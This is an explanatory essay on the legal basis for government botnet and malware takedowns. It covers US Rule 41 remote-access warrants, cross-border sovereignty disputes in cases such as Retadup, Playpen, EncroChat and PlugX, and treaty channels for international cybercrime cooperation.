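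Some of the shells remained at the end of March. In an affidavit published with the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), an FBI agent told a court in Houston that most of the remaining victims were unlikely to remove the shells, because the files were hard to find or the victims lacked the skill. He asked for a remote-access warrant so that the FBI could remove them.

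Attachment A to this warrant, headed "Property to be Searched", lists file paths instead of the street address that a warrant for a house would give. Each path runs from a server's web address through a folder called "system_web" to a file name, so it identifies one web shell on one server even if the FBI doesn't know where the server is or who owns it. The published copy hides the server names and most of each file name.

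Attachment B lists the web shells themselves as the things to be seized. It also authorises agents to send commands through the shells to delete them. Apart from that, agents may not copy anything on the servers or alter how they work, and they may not take any physical property. The agent proposed to deal with each shell in this order:

1. Connect to the web shell at the listed path and enter its password.
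2. Copy the shell as evidence.
3. Send a delete command through the shell, which makes the server erase that one file.

The affidavit then addresses each condition in the rule. The agent argued that the servers were "damaged" because the web shells impaired their integrity. He used public registration records and the servers' internet addresses to name eight districts, including southern Texas, Massachusetts and Idaho. The FBI had tested the command on one of its own servers, where it deleted the shell and affected nothing else, and had briefed an outside expert on the code.

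The agent asked for 14 days from 9 April to complete the operation and for permission to delay notifying owners until 9 May. The FBI finished early, and prosecutors asked the court to unseal most of the papers on 13 April. The FBI planned to email owners whose contact details were public. The Justice Department announced that it had removed web shells from hundreds of computers, but warned that owners might still need to update their software and expel hackers from their networks.

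Iftimie believes this was the first time the Justice Department had used criminal-law powers to enter victims' systems on a wide scale and remove malware. The operation against Emotet, another botnet, had nearly done the same a few weeks earlier. In an affidavit for a further Emotet warrant, the Justice Department (2021) reported that about 2,000 computers in the United States had received a law-enforcement file under previous warrants. Iftimie distinguishes that case because foreign police, not American agents, communicated with the infected computers, though the difference may matter little to the computers' owners.

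### From deleting files to changing settings

In March 2022, a court in western Pennsylvania issued the Cyclops Blink warrant, which allowed the FBI to retrieve data from the malware on the botnet's command devices, delete the malware and block remote access. Agents also closed the external management ports that the hackers had been using to connect, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Shut Down Russia-linked "Cyclops Blink" Botnet That Infected Thousands of Devices* (2022). The devices were firewalls belonging to ordinary owners, so the FBI was changing settings on other people's equipment as well as removing files from it. The Justice Department told owners that they still had to fix the underlying weakness themselves.

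The KV Botnet operation, made public in January 2024, changed more settings. Hackers known as Volt Typhoon, whom the US government says China sponsors, had been hiding their traffic by sending it through old home and small-office routers. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* sought permission to delete the malware, block its traffic and stop the private connections the hackers had set up. If any malware remained, the FBI would make it communicate only with the router it was on. Restarting a router would undo the blocking but leave the router open to reinfection.

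This time Attachment A covered, instead of a list of paths, any router in the United States that the FBI identified by sending out one of the botnet's own commands, to which only infected routers would respond. The FBI had already found hundreds of them, but the judge approved a method of finding routers rather than a complete list.

Edgar counts four almost identical warrants in that operation. In 2024, agents working against PlugX, a different piece of malware, filed the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure Warrant*. In April 2026, Reuters reported another court-authorised operation, against a network of routers that Russian military intelligence was using to intercept internet traffic.

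### Altering private devices without asking the owner

After the Exchange operation, the legal scholar James Dempsey wrote that the government had "crossed a Rubicon" by entering the computers of people it did not suspect of anything. Edgar, who teaches cybersecurity at Brown University and Harvard Law School, supports cleaning infected routers but thinks a search warrant is the wrong legal basis for it. He argues that warrants exist to investigate crimes, whereas these operations are meant to stop a security threat, and the hackers will almost certainly never face an American court. The judge hears only from the government, decides only whether there is probable cause, and is not required to ask whether a command might break the routers.

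Edgar also worries that if agents can "seize" code by deleting it, as the government argues, they might one day delete file-sharing programs, or encryption software if Congress made it illegal. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) would not currently allow a nationwide warrant against a file-sharing program that people had installed willingly, because their computers would not be "damaged". Edgar accepts that the rule has limits but points out that the judiciary could expand it.

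His concern may apply even without a future amendment. The "damaged" condition applies only when prosecutors want one warrant to cover many districts. For a computer in the judge's own district, they can use the ordinary rule, which lacks that condition, and could make the same argument that deletion is a form of seizure.

In the KV Botnet affidavit, the Justice Department replied to the objection that the owners were innocent by citing *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily*. In that 1978 case, the Supreme Court upheld a search of a student newspaper's offices although the police did not suspect the newspaper of a crime. The department also acknowledged that its commands interfere with the owners' property, and gave this as its reason for seeking a warrant.

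It also argues that the commands are narrow. Routers without the malware could not receive them, and the commands did not affect a router's legitimate functions in FBI tests. The agents would not collect the contents of anyone's communications. The FBI would ask internet providers to send their customers a copy of the warrant, and would publish a notice telling owners they could reverse the changes. But the FBI asked to delay these notifications for up to 60 days, so owners could not object beforehand.

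Iftimie also defends the operation on practical grounds, arguing that many of the remaining Exchange victims were small and medium-sized businesses and that contacting them one by one would have taken time and left them exposed. Although the victims had not consented, a judge had reviewed the plan.

*Zurcher* is a good answer to the claim that agents cannot search an innocent person's property, but it offers less support for deletion, because the police in that case were looking for photographs, not trying to change anything the newspaper owned. The evidence that the commands are narrow is more persuasive, though it comes mainly from the FBI's own tests. Edgar himself wrote in 2024 that the operations had apparently caused no harm.

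The disagreement is therefore largely about who should check the FBI's work. Edgar wants Congress to pass a law that allows the government to remove malware from hijacked devices, provided the operation does not disrupt the device or copy other data. The FBI says it already meets those conditions. Under Edgar's proposal, those conditions would become legal requirements, judges could consult independent technical experts, and the government would have to report any mistakes.

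### Whether a court has tested the theory

The closest contested rulings come from the Playpen case, which began before the 2016 amendment. Playpen was a website for sharing images of child sexual abuse, whose visitors hid their locations with the Tor browser. The FBI took over the site and, under a single warrant, sent visitors' computers a program that revealed their internet addresses. The investigation led to well over 100 arrests. Defendants argued that the magistrate judge had no power to authorise searches outside her district. Several federal courts agreed but generally let prosecutors use the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

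Those rulings concerned the old geographical limit and searches of suspects' computers, not whether agents can delete malware from a victim's computer. Neither Edgar nor the Congressional Research Service, both writing in 2024, cites a case in which a court heard both sides on that question. Such cases may exist, but there are reasons to expect few.

The operators have a motive to challenge the warrants, but most are beyond the reach of American courts, and those who do appear may not be entitled to object. Two prosecutors explain elsewhere in the Department of Justice Journal of Federal Law and Practice that a defendant must show that a search affected his own property or privacy. A hacker would struggle to show this for a search of a stranger's router. Pyotr Levashov, who ran Kelihos, did appear in an American court and pleaded guilty in September 2018. The owners of the infected devices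 could object, but they learn of the search afterwards, and removing the malware has usually done them no harm. An owner whose router stopped working after an FBI command would have a better reason to sue.

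## Acting on computers in another country without asking first

An American warrant lets FBI agents alter a stranger's computer, but it has no force in other countries. In a large operation, most of the infected computers may be abroad, as they were when the FBI had a program sent to QakBot's victims to uninstall the malware. Governments have never agreed on when police can alter computers in another country without its permission.

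### Why a remote command may breach sovereignty

In the 1927 *Lotus* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless international law permits it. The American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers and judges, applied this principle to policing in its 1987 summary of foreign relations law, writing that police officers may carry out their functions in another state only if that state consents.

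The classic breach of sovereignty is an officer crossing a border to arrest someone. An agent in Virginia who sends a command to an infected computer in Peru doesn't cross a border, but the command makes the computer copy or delete files in Peru, where the local police would need authority under Peruvian law to do the same. Peru could therefore regard the command as foreign policing on its territory. The agent might also be committing a crime under Peru's hacking laws, and an American warrant would not necessarily be a defence in a Peruvian court.

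Governments disagree about how strictly the principle of sovereignty applies online. In 2018 the UK's Attorney General said that international law has no specific rule against cyber operations that violate sovereignty, beyond the ban on coercive interference in another state's affairs. France took a stricter view in 2019, when its armed forces ministry wrote that a state could breach French sovereignty by penetrating French computer systems without permission or by using digital means to cause effects on French territory. In *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime*, Wilde and Landi (2024) conclude that states broadly accept that cross-border intrusions can violate sovereignty, but that there are often good reasons for such intrusions.

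How much the police change on the foreign machine probably matters too. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized domain names used by QScan and QTRouter, two tools a Chinese group had used to infect devices around the world and disguise its attacks. Both tools had the domains written into them and needed them to communicate and authenticate, so the seizures stopped both from working, according to Help Net Security's *FBI takes down China-linked hacking network* (2026). The foreign devices lost contact with their operators even though the department had only taken over domain names. A command that makes a foreign device delete files is harder to describe as a purely domestic act.

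### Whether Rule 41 claims power abroad

The drafting history of Rule 41(b)(6) suggests that "outside that district" does not include other countries, although the words could be read that way. The Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules wrote in its note that a judge could issue a warrant even when the data was, or might be, outside the judge's own district, and "district" in this rule means one of the 94 American districts. Where Rule 41 covers property outside every district, it lists the places, such as US territories and the premises of American embassies.

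The Department of Justice (2013) proposed the amendment in a letter to the committee, and said it did not intend to authorise searches in foreign countries. If a computer turned out to be abroad, it said, the warrant would have no effect there, but having obtained one would help to show that the agents had acted reasonably. The law professors Kerr and Murphy, in *Government Hacking to Light the Dark Web*, also accept that the warrant does not authorise searching a computer that turns out to be in another country.

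The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that the amendment authorised searches abroad that bypassed the formal process for requesting another state's help (CDT, 2016). This overstates what the rule authorises, but it was reasonable to expect that agents would conduct such searches, because the amendment also covers computers whose location is unknown.

Under Rule 41(b)(6)(A), a judge can approve a remote search when someone has used technology to conceal the district where a computer is. People commonly do this with the Tor browser, which passes a user's traffic through several other computers so that websites receive only the address of the last one. Before this provision was added, agents could struggle to get a warrant in these cases. In 2013 a magistrate judge in Texas refused to let the FBI search a computer it suspected had been used in a fraud. The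 computer's last known internet address was in a foreign country. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* explains that the government could not establish where the computer was, so the search would have fallen outside Rule 41 and violated the Fourth Amendment.

An FBI agent can now obtain the warrant first and find out afterwards where the computer is. The warrant covers the search if the computer is in Ohio, but if it is in Denmark, the agent has already searched it without authority from either country's courts. That search is not necessarily illegal under American law, because the warrant requirement does not generally protect a foreigner's property abroad. *The Fourth Amendment and the Dark Web* (Hightower, 2021) points out that the amendment to the warrant rule also left several constitutional questions open, including how specifically a warrant must describe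 a computer that agents cannot locate.

Computers in a botnet are usually easier to locate, because a sinkhole records their internet addresses, which generally indicate the country. Investigators can therefore exclude most foreign machines from an operation. In the KV Botnet operation, the FBI sought permission to clean only the routers in the United States. Some machines will still appear to be in the wrong country because their owners use a proxy or a virtual private network.

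### What the Budapest Convention permits

The main treaty on this subject is the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001. In two situations, Article 32 lets police in one member state obtain data stored in another without asking that state's government.

The first covers data that is open to the public. A German detective can read a public web page wherever the server is. The second covers data that police access with the voluntary consent of someone legally entitled to disclose it. If a suspect in Germany keeps his email on a server in France and freely agrees to let the police see it, the detective can open the account from a computer in Germany.

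A botnet clean-up fits neither situation. The malware's files aren't public, and the owners of the infected computers haven't consented, usually because nobody has told them about the infection. Asking each owner for consent would take as long as getting them to remove the malware themselves. Article 32 also allows police only to "access or receive" stored data, so it would not cover deletion even if the owner consented.

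According to the treaty's explanatory report, its drafters discussed other cases at length, could not agree on a general rule, and decided neither to authorise nor to forbid them. A state that accesses computers abroad without anyone's consent therefore has to rely on customary international law, which comes from what states do in the belief that it is lawful. Russia objects even to the treaty's narrow exception for consent, and gives it as a reason for not joining.

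### Ghappour, Kerr and Murphy on hidden computers

In *Searching Places Unknown*, the legal scholar Ahmed Ghappour called police use of hacking tools on the dark web a "looming flashpoint" between criminal procedure and international law. Agents who search computers in unknown places will inevitably search some in other countries. Ghappour warned that foreign governments might take offence or prosecute the agents, and that the searches might break the rule requiring consent.

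Ghappour's example of a prosecution was from 2002, when Russia charged FBI agents who had used a suspect's username and password to enter his account on a Russian server. He also worried that ordinary American agents could cause a diplomatic dispute without understanding the risk, because American law doesn't require a warrant for a search abroad and no statute requires senior officials to approve the search. He recommended more supervision within the executive branch.

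Kerr and Murphy replied that Ghappour had not found a single case in which hacking a hidden computer caused such a dispute. They noted that the Russian case involved neither a hacking tool nor the dark web. As a counterexample, they cited a case in which Australian police investigating a child abuse site hacked at least one computer in the United States. American authorities took up the investigation rather than protesting, and brought charges based on what the Australians had found.

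Kerr and Murphy also disputed the law. The 1987 rule on consent dates from before the modern internet, and all the examples published with it involve officers who physically entered another country. The rule also assumes that police can ask for consent before they act. When a suspect uses Tor, they can't, because nobody knows which government to ask, and police often use the hacking tool to find that out. If the rule still applied, no government could lawfully look for the suspect, even if every government wanted him found. Kerr and Murphy think it more plausible that states accept a search that is necessary to discover whose consent is required.

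Both sides discuss Playpen, the child abuse website where the FBI used a program to find visitors' internet addresses. Wilde and Landi report that the FBI seized the site's server in North Carolina in 2015 and ran the site for two weeks, and they count more than 1,300 affected users. A defence lawyer later told a federal court that the program had reached more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries, all under one warrant from a magistrate judge in Virginia.

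Playpen largely supports Kerr and Murphy on relations between governments. They knew of no government that had objected, and a Europol presentation suggested that European and Australian authorities had worked with the Americans. The case also weakens Ghappour's claim about ordinary agents, since an FBI agent testified that several levels of management at the FBI and the Justice Department had discussed the program. Other governments had their own reasons not to complain. Britain and France gave their police new hacking powers in 2016, and Germany extended its police's hacking powers to more types of crime the following year.

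The case is weaker evidence about international law. A government may not object to a search because it doesn't know about it, or because it doesn't want to defend people who visit such a site. Neither reason implies that it considers the search lawful. Kerr and Murphy themselves expect much more opposition if police investigate conduct that is not a crime in every country where they search. Other governments would probably object if a state used the same program to identify its critics abroad.

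Their best argument also depends on the suspect's location being hidden. Police who run a botnet's command server can see roughly where its infected computers are, so they usually know whose consent they would need. An uninstall command also changes the computer, whereas the Playpen program only collected information. Defending an unannounced clean-up abroad therefore requires a different argument, perhaps that the victim's government would welcome the help.

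### Retadup: cleaning foreign computers from France

In 2019, French police removed malware from a very large number of computers in other countries. The malware, a worm called Retadup, had infected Windows computers, mostly in Latin America, and generally used them to mine cryptocurrency for its operators. The Czech security company Avast discovered a flaw in how the infected computers communicated with their command server. The flaw allowed whoever controlled the server to make the malware delete itself, without running any new program on the victims' computers.

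Most of the command infrastructure was in France, so Avast contacted the French Gendarmerie in March 2019. The gendarmes obtained a copy of the server's disk from the hosting company while Avast tested the removal method. They had to work quietly, because operators who noticed could have installed something worse while they still controlled the infected computers. With a prosecutor's approval, the gendarmes replaced the server on 2 July with one that sent the self-destruct response to every infected computer that connected. The FBI dealt with the infrastructure in the United States. By late August the replacement server had removed more than 850,000 infections.

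France could argue that it had acted only at home. The server was in France, French law covered its seizure, and the gendarmes never opened a connection to a computer abroad, since the server replied only to infected computers that contacted it. US authorities could have made the same argument about Coreflood in 2011, when their substitute server also replied only to computers that contacted it.

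But a computer in Peru, where Avast found the most Retadup infections, contacted the server because criminals had programmed it to. Neither its owner nor the Peruvian government had invited France to send a command. The command deleted files in Peru, as the gendarmes intended. A few weeks later, the French armed forces ministry published its view that causing effects on French territory by digital means could breach French sovereignty. By that standard, several Latin American governments would have had grounds to complain about the operation.

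No government is known to have objected to the Retadup takedown. The public accounts by Avast and the Gendarmerie describe cooperation with the FBI but don't mention any requests to the countries where most of the victims were. If France did ask them privately, the case is weak evidence about acting without consent. If it didn't, the case is better evidence of tolerance than Playpen, because the French police could see where the computers were and altered them anyway. The operation was also easy to tolerate, because the police removed software that only the criminals wanted and no serious damage was reported. It would have been harder to tolerate if a faulty command had disabled hospital computers in Lima.

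### EncroChat and the duty to notify

EU law allows police to do some hacking in another state without its prior consent, but they must tell that state. The leading case concerns EncroChat, a company that sold phones with encrypted messaging, many of them to criminals. Its server was at a hosting company in Roubaix, in northern France. In spring 2020, with a French court's permission, investigators placed spyware on the server and sent it to the phones disguised as an update. The spyware collected data from 32,477 of the 66,134 registered users. Those users were in 122 countries, with about 4,600 in Germany.

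German police received the data on users in Germany through Europol. German prosecutors then got permission to use it in court through a European Investigation Order, a standard request for evidence between EU states. A Berlin court trying one of the users for drug offences doubted that this was lawful and referred questions to the EU Court of Justice.

In April 2024, in case C-670/22, the Court of Justice ruled that infiltrating phones to collect messages, traffic data and location data is an "interception of telecommunications" under the directive that created the investigation order. Article 31 of the directive applies when one member state can intercept the communications of a person in another without that state's technical help. The intercepting state must notify the other before it starts if it knows where the person is, and otherwise as soon as it finds out. If it cannot tell which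 authority in the other state is responsible, it can notify any authority there that it considers suitable.

The notified state then has 96 hours to react. If it would not have allowed the interception in a similar domestic case, it can require the other state to stop and can forbid or restrict the use of material already collected. France therefore did not need Germany's agreement before it began, but it had to give Germany an opportunity to object.

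The Court of Justice also held that the duty to notify protects the people under surveillance as well as the sovereignty of the state they are in. This is a problem for any theory that relies on governments' silence. Germany had good reason to welcome the EncroChat data and did not object, yet a German defendant could still argue in court that France had broken a rule meant partly to protect him. Winning that argument would not automatically exclude the evidence, because national law largely governs admissibility. But the Court of Justice did require national courts to disregard evidence that the defendant cannot comment on effectively and that is likely to have a decisive influence on the verdict.

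The rule binds only the EU states that take part in the directive, so it did not protect EncroChat users in most of the 122 countries. It also applies only to interception. Police who delete malware without reading anyone's communications are probably not intercepting anything, so Article 31 would not require them to notify anyone.

### PlugX: asking each country first

The clean-up of PlugX, malware often linked to the Chinese hacking group Mustang Panda, is the main example of the opposite approach. One version spread by itself on USB flash drives, and all known copies of it contacted the same IP address. In September 2023, researchers at the French security company Sekoia took over that address by renting it from a hosting company for $7. Aimé and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that hundreds of thousands of other addresses contacted it in the first weeks, and warn that anyone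 else who gained control of it could send the infected machines any command.

Sekoia counted about 2.5 million PlugX infections in more than 170 countries, over 80% of them in about 15 countries, according to Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*. Sekoia had two ways to remove the malware. It could send PlugX's own self-delete command, which cleaned only the computer, or run new code that also cleaned any flash drive plugged in at the time. The second method was more intrusive because it would have changed files on people's personal drives. Neither method could reach an unplugged drive or a computer that never went online, so an infected drive might later reinfect a clean machine.

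Technically, Sekoia could have sent the self-delete command to every machine that contacted it, much as the gendarmes had done with Retadup. The Record reported that Sekoia's researchers were worried about the legal consequences of cleaning computers on that scale. They instead gave the data to national computer emergency teams and police forces, and asked each country to decide whether to clean the machines on its own territory, an approach Sekoia called "sovereign disinfection".

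In July 2024 French judicial authorities opened an operation on that basis, and France offered Sekoia's tool to other countries through Europol, as Sekoia told The Hacker News (2024). Sekoia built a website where officials from a participating country could log in, see statistics about infections there, and select networks or address ranges to clean. When a machine contacted the sinkhole, the server checked its address against those selections. If the address matched, the server sent the removal command and recorded doing so; otherwise it left the machine infected.

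Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* gives the number of countries that took each step:

| Step | Countries | Approximate share of 170 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the sinkhole's records | 34 | 20% |
| Expressed interest in removal | 22 | 13% |
| Carried out removal | 10 | 6% |

The sinkhole sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 internet addresses. Nobody has published the number of computers cleaned, and neither figure is a good substitute for it. An office with fifty infected computers may have a single public address, and one laptop can use several addresses over a few months. Each address received about 11 commands on average, probably because either many computers shared an address or flash drives kept reinfecting the same computers.

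Even allowing for this uncertainty, the result was far smaller than both the 2.5 million infections Sekoia had counted and Retadup's 850,000. The two malware families differ in how they spread and how often they contact their servers, so the contrast does not purely reflect the effect of requiring consent. But most of the shortfall came before any technical problem could arise, because four-fifths of the affected countries did not request the data. Some may have had few infections, no officials with time to deal with them, or no law that allowed the police to change a victim's computer. The French operation also began about ten months after Sekoia took over the address, and the machines remained open to whoever next gained control of it.

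The United States removed the malware from American computers itself, under the ordinary American procedure. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the Justice Department and the FBI obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania. They probably needed that many because each generally lasted only 14 days. Working with the French, the FBI identified infected computers in the United States and had PlugX's self-delete command sent to them. The command removed the malware's files and registry entries, stopped the program and then deleted it. The Justice Department announced in January 2025 that the operation had cleaned about 4,258 American computers and networks.

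American agents acted only on computers in the United States, so the operation raised no question about another country's sovereignty. In the Sekoia scheme, too, each government authorised changes only on its own territory. But a government can give permission without the owner's agreement. The American owners learned of the removal afterwards, through their internet providers, and relied on the judge's review of the warrant for protection. In the ten countries that used Sekoia's website, owners' protection depended on what local law required before an official could select a range of addresses.

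Kerr and Murphy took the lack of protest after Playpen as a sign that other governments accepted the search. Sekoia, by contrast, needed a government to say yes, so a country that never replied had in effect refused, and its infected computers kept PlugX unless their owners found and removed it themselves.

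## Legal channels for asking another country to act

When Sekoia offered governments a way to clean PlugX from computers on their territory, none of them had a duty to reply, and most did nothing. Treaties can create such a duty. Mutual legal assistance is the formal process by which one state asks another to gather evidence or seize property for it. The requested state's officers do the work under their own law, so no state polices another's territory. The process is slow. Governments have agreed on several faster instruments, but most only help investigators get data, which is not enough to shut a network down.

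### A request to seize one server

Suppose prosecutors in Latvia discover that a botnet's command-and-control server is in a data centre in Virginia, and they want the American authorities to seize it. They draft a request that sets out the offence, the facts, the server's location and the measure they want, and they usually have to translate it. They then pass it to their central authority, the office that each country designates to send and receive requests under the mutual legal assistance treaty. The American central authority is the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs. Its lawyers check each request against the treaty and American law, then decide how to carry it out and who should do it, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Criminal Division's Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021).

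A request may also have to meet a test of dual criminality, meaning that the act is a crime in both countries. The offence can have a different name in each, as long as the suspects' conduct would break both countries' laws. Treaties differ on when they require this, but states commonly insist on it for searches and seizures. American law allows a search warrant on another country's behalf only if the conduct would be punishable by more than a year in prison had it happened in the United States.

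Hacking normally passes this test because most countries have made it a crime, but definitions vary. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* reproduces a reservation in which Azerbaijan limits criminal liability for interfering with electronic data to cases of serious harm. If malware only passed strangers' traffic through a router, an Azerbaijani court might not consider the harm serious. An AI model that its owner runs lawfully would be a bigger problem, because prosecutors would have no crime to name in the request.

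The Latvian request now needs an American court order. Since 2009, a federal judge has been able to issue a search warrant based solely on a foreign request, either in the district where the evidence is or in Washington, DC. The judge still applies the American probable cause standard, which many foreign requests don't meet at first. Staff at the Office of International Affairs told the auditors that even some of their most sophisticated partners often had to supply more information at least once. Foreign prosecutors sometimes wrongly assumed that an American attorney could order a company to hand over documents without going to court.

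Once the judge signs the warrant, American agents can seize the server or copy its disk. A copy is often enough for a trial and avoids disrupting any other customers who share the machine, but it leaves the botnet running. The Latvians therefore have to ask for the server itself, and the warrant has to allow agents to remove it. The Office of International Affairs then sends the evidence to Latvia. Treaties often let the sending country restrict use of the evidence to the case described in the request.

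### How long a request takes

Published figures cover requests for evidence in general, mostly for data held by companies, so they are only a rough guide to how long it takes to seize a server. The committee that oversees the Budapest Convention studied these requests in 2013 and 2014 and found that responses took between 6 and 24 months, according to *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, a summary by the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis. The committee's own report, the Council of Europe's *T-CY assessment report* (2014), adds that investigators often abandoned cases.

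The American audit measured how long the FBI took to return results to the Office of International Affairs, which is one stage of the process. This took 12 to 18 months on average before 2015. After the FBI set up a dedicated unit, the average fell to about four months per item between December 2016 and May 2020. One request can contain several items, and the legal review, the court application and the return of the evidence add to the total time.

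Part of the delay arose because American officials generally ranked foreign requests below extraditions and the United States' own requests to other countries. In 2013, Latvia's Prosecutor General held a press conference to criticise the Americans for slow replies, although the Office of International Affairs considered Latvia one of its most reliable partners in Eastern Europe. The office later set up two teams for incoming requests and cut its pending cases from nearly 6,300 in February 2016 to about 3,800 in May 2018, but the number then generally rose again. In April 2021, 27 of the two teams' 28 attorneys each had more than the 150 cases that the office considered the most an attorney could manage. The official overseeing the office later told Bloomberg Tax that the volume of requests had kept rising since the audit.

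Investigators can sometimes avoid the formal process by contacting foreign police directly. The Council of Europe committee estimated that investigators did this 10 to 50 times as often as they made formal requests. Direct contact is useful for finding out where a server is or who rents it, but courts often cannot accept the information as evidence. Anything that requires a court order, such as a forced search, still needs a formal request.

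An operator can move a command server in much less than six months. Slow requests don't necessarily prevent a takedown, because prosecutors can prepare them in secret and have every order ready for the same morning, as they did for SocksEscort. But slow requests are a serious problem if the operator moves the server to another country during the preparations, or if the authorities cannot wait.

### When a state can refuse

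The Budapest Convention requires its members to assist one another "to the widest extent possible", according to the Centre for Internet and Society's *International Cooperation in Cybercrime*. But where no other treaty governs the request, a member can refuse if it considers the offence political, or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. It can also postpone help to protect its own investigation. Other treaties add grounds for refusal, such as a belief that the request aims to punish someone for their race, religion or political opinions. Many states also refuse to help in a case that could end in a death sentence without assurances that it won't.

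The phrase "essential interests" is vague, and the requested state decides what it covers. If American prosecutors asked Russia to seize a server that they believed Russian military intelligence was using, Russia could refuse on security grounds. Most criminal botnets don't give a government such an obvious reason to refuse. A request can also fail without a formal refusal if a local judge finds the facts insufficient or the local police lack the power to take the requested action.

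### Faster ways to get data

The Budapest Convention's quickest tool is a preservation request, which asks another state to prevent the deletion of particular data while the full request is on its way. The requested state must keep the data available for at least 60 days and generally cannot insist on dual criminality. Every member must also keep a contact point open 24 hours a day. The convention is in force, and Papua New Guinea became its 82nd member in May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026).

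In the Latvian example, the American contact point could quickly arrange for the hosting company to save a copy of the server's contents, but the server would go on sending commands. To see the contents, Latvia would have to make a full request under Article 31, which covers stored data and calls for a faster response when the data is likely to disappear.

The convention's Second Additional Protocol would let investigators directly ask a foreign registrar who registered a domain name, or order a foreign service provider to identify a customer. It also provides for faster help in emergencies. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect, and it was not in force in mid-November 2026, when the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* listed 52 signatures but only four ratifications. Eurojust's president wrote in Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic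 Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) that he expected it to take effect in August.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 allows the United States to make similar agreements with individual countries, under which a foreign authority can send its order directly to an American company without going through the Office of International Affairs. The authority can demand stored messages or have the company capture new ones as people send them. American investigators get the same access to companies in the partner country. PolicyRisk lists agreements in force with the United Kingdom since October 2022 and Australia since January 2024, and reports that talks with the European Union and Canada were still under way in 2026.

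The EU's e-Evidence rules apply the same idea among its member states. Since 18 August 2026, authorities in one state have been able to order a company in another to preserve or hand over data, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *The EU's e-Evidence Package Takes Effect Today*. The company normally has 10 days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. The rules cover hosting companies and domain registrars, so investigators can use these orders to find out who rents a server.

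National authorities were not fully prepared for the new rules. In March 2026, the European Commission began infringement proceedings against 22 member states for failing to report that they had fully adopted the accompanying directive, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). In the SIRIUS report's survey, 8% of law-enforcement officers were very familiar with the rules, and 40% were not familiar with them at all.

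Many companies already answered foreign investigators voluntarily. Europol and Eurojust counted 303,289 requests from EU authorities to a sample of companies in 2024, about 3.5 times as many as in 2018, and 76% succeeded. Google and Meta received 82% of the requests. The companies' answers help investigators identify suspects but don't take servers offline.

### European orders and joint investigation teams

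Authorities can use two older EU instruments to act on the machine itself. The European Investigation Order, which most EU states use, replaces the traditional letter of request with a standard form. The receiving state must generally carry out the order as if one of its own authorities had issued it. It has 30 days to decide whether to accept the order and another 90 to carry it out, and can extend both periods. For certain listed offences, including computer-related crime, it cannot refuse because the conduct is not a crime under its own law, provided the offence carries at least three years in prison in the issuing state.

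A German prosecutor could use an investigation order to have Dutch police search a data centre and seize a server. If the operators were about to wipe it, the prosecutor could ask the Dutch authorities to secure it first, and they would have to decide within 24 hours where practicable. The purpose of the order must be to obtain evidence, so a prosecutor who only wanted the server shut down would need another legal basis.

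A freezing order might provide that basis. Since December 2020, most EU states have had to recognise one another's orders to freeze property that a court may later confiscate, including the tools of a crime. In urgent cases, the receiving state has 48 hours to decide whether to recognise the order and another 48 to carry it out. A freezing order therefore suits the seizure of hardware better than an investigation order does, but prosecutors still need a criminal case in which confiscation is possible.

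In a joint investigation team, investigators from several states work on the same case under a written agreement that sets the team's purpose, members and duration. In the EU, the legal basis is a 2000 convention on mutual assistance and a 2002 decision that put the convention's rules on these teams into effect sooner. Countries elsewhere can rely on other treaties, such as the UN's 2000 convention against organised crime.

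Members of a joint investigation team share evidence directly instead of sending a new request each time. If the team needs to search a Dutch data centre, its Dutch members ask their own authorities, so no formal request from another country is needed. The search must still meet the same conditions under Dutch law as in a domestic case.

### The UN convention and its critics

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. It takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2025). By 6 November 2026, 95 states had signed it but only three had ratified it, according to Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026). The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. A signature alone does not oblige a state to answer requests, so the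 convention is still far from usable.

Russia and China have signed the UN Cybercrime Convention, though neither belongs to the Budapest Convention. If they ratified it, other members would gain a treaty channel to them specifically for cybercrime. The United States, which leads many takedowns, has not signed. A State Department spokesperson told reporters in 2025 that it "continues to review the treaty", according to Malwarebytes' *Around 70 countries sign new UN Cybercrime Convention* (2025).

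The convention would provide for preservation requests and its own 24-hour contact network. Critics object most to the requirement that members help collect electronic evidence of any "serious" crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. *Countries are hiding censorship in 'cybercrime' bills*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, argues that many governments impose such sentences for speech, so they could request data about their critics. They could also ask the other state to keep the request secret, so the person concerned might never find out.

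FIRE adds that the convention gives governments an incentive to raise penalties, because a longer sentence brings an offence within its scope. It cites a 2026 Malaysian bill that sets a sentence of up to seven years for making realistic computer-generated content in order to break another law. The free-expression group Article 19 warns that this bill could cover satire and journalism. Human Rights Watch's *Next Steps for Mitigating Harm in the UN Cybercrime Convention* (2025) calls the treaty "badly flawed" and says negotiators were deeply divided over its scope and the role of human rights standards. CADE's *Civil-society groups warn UN cybercrime treaty could threaten human rights* reports that a coalition of more than 20 organisations urged governments not to sign or ratify the treaty without stronger safeguards.

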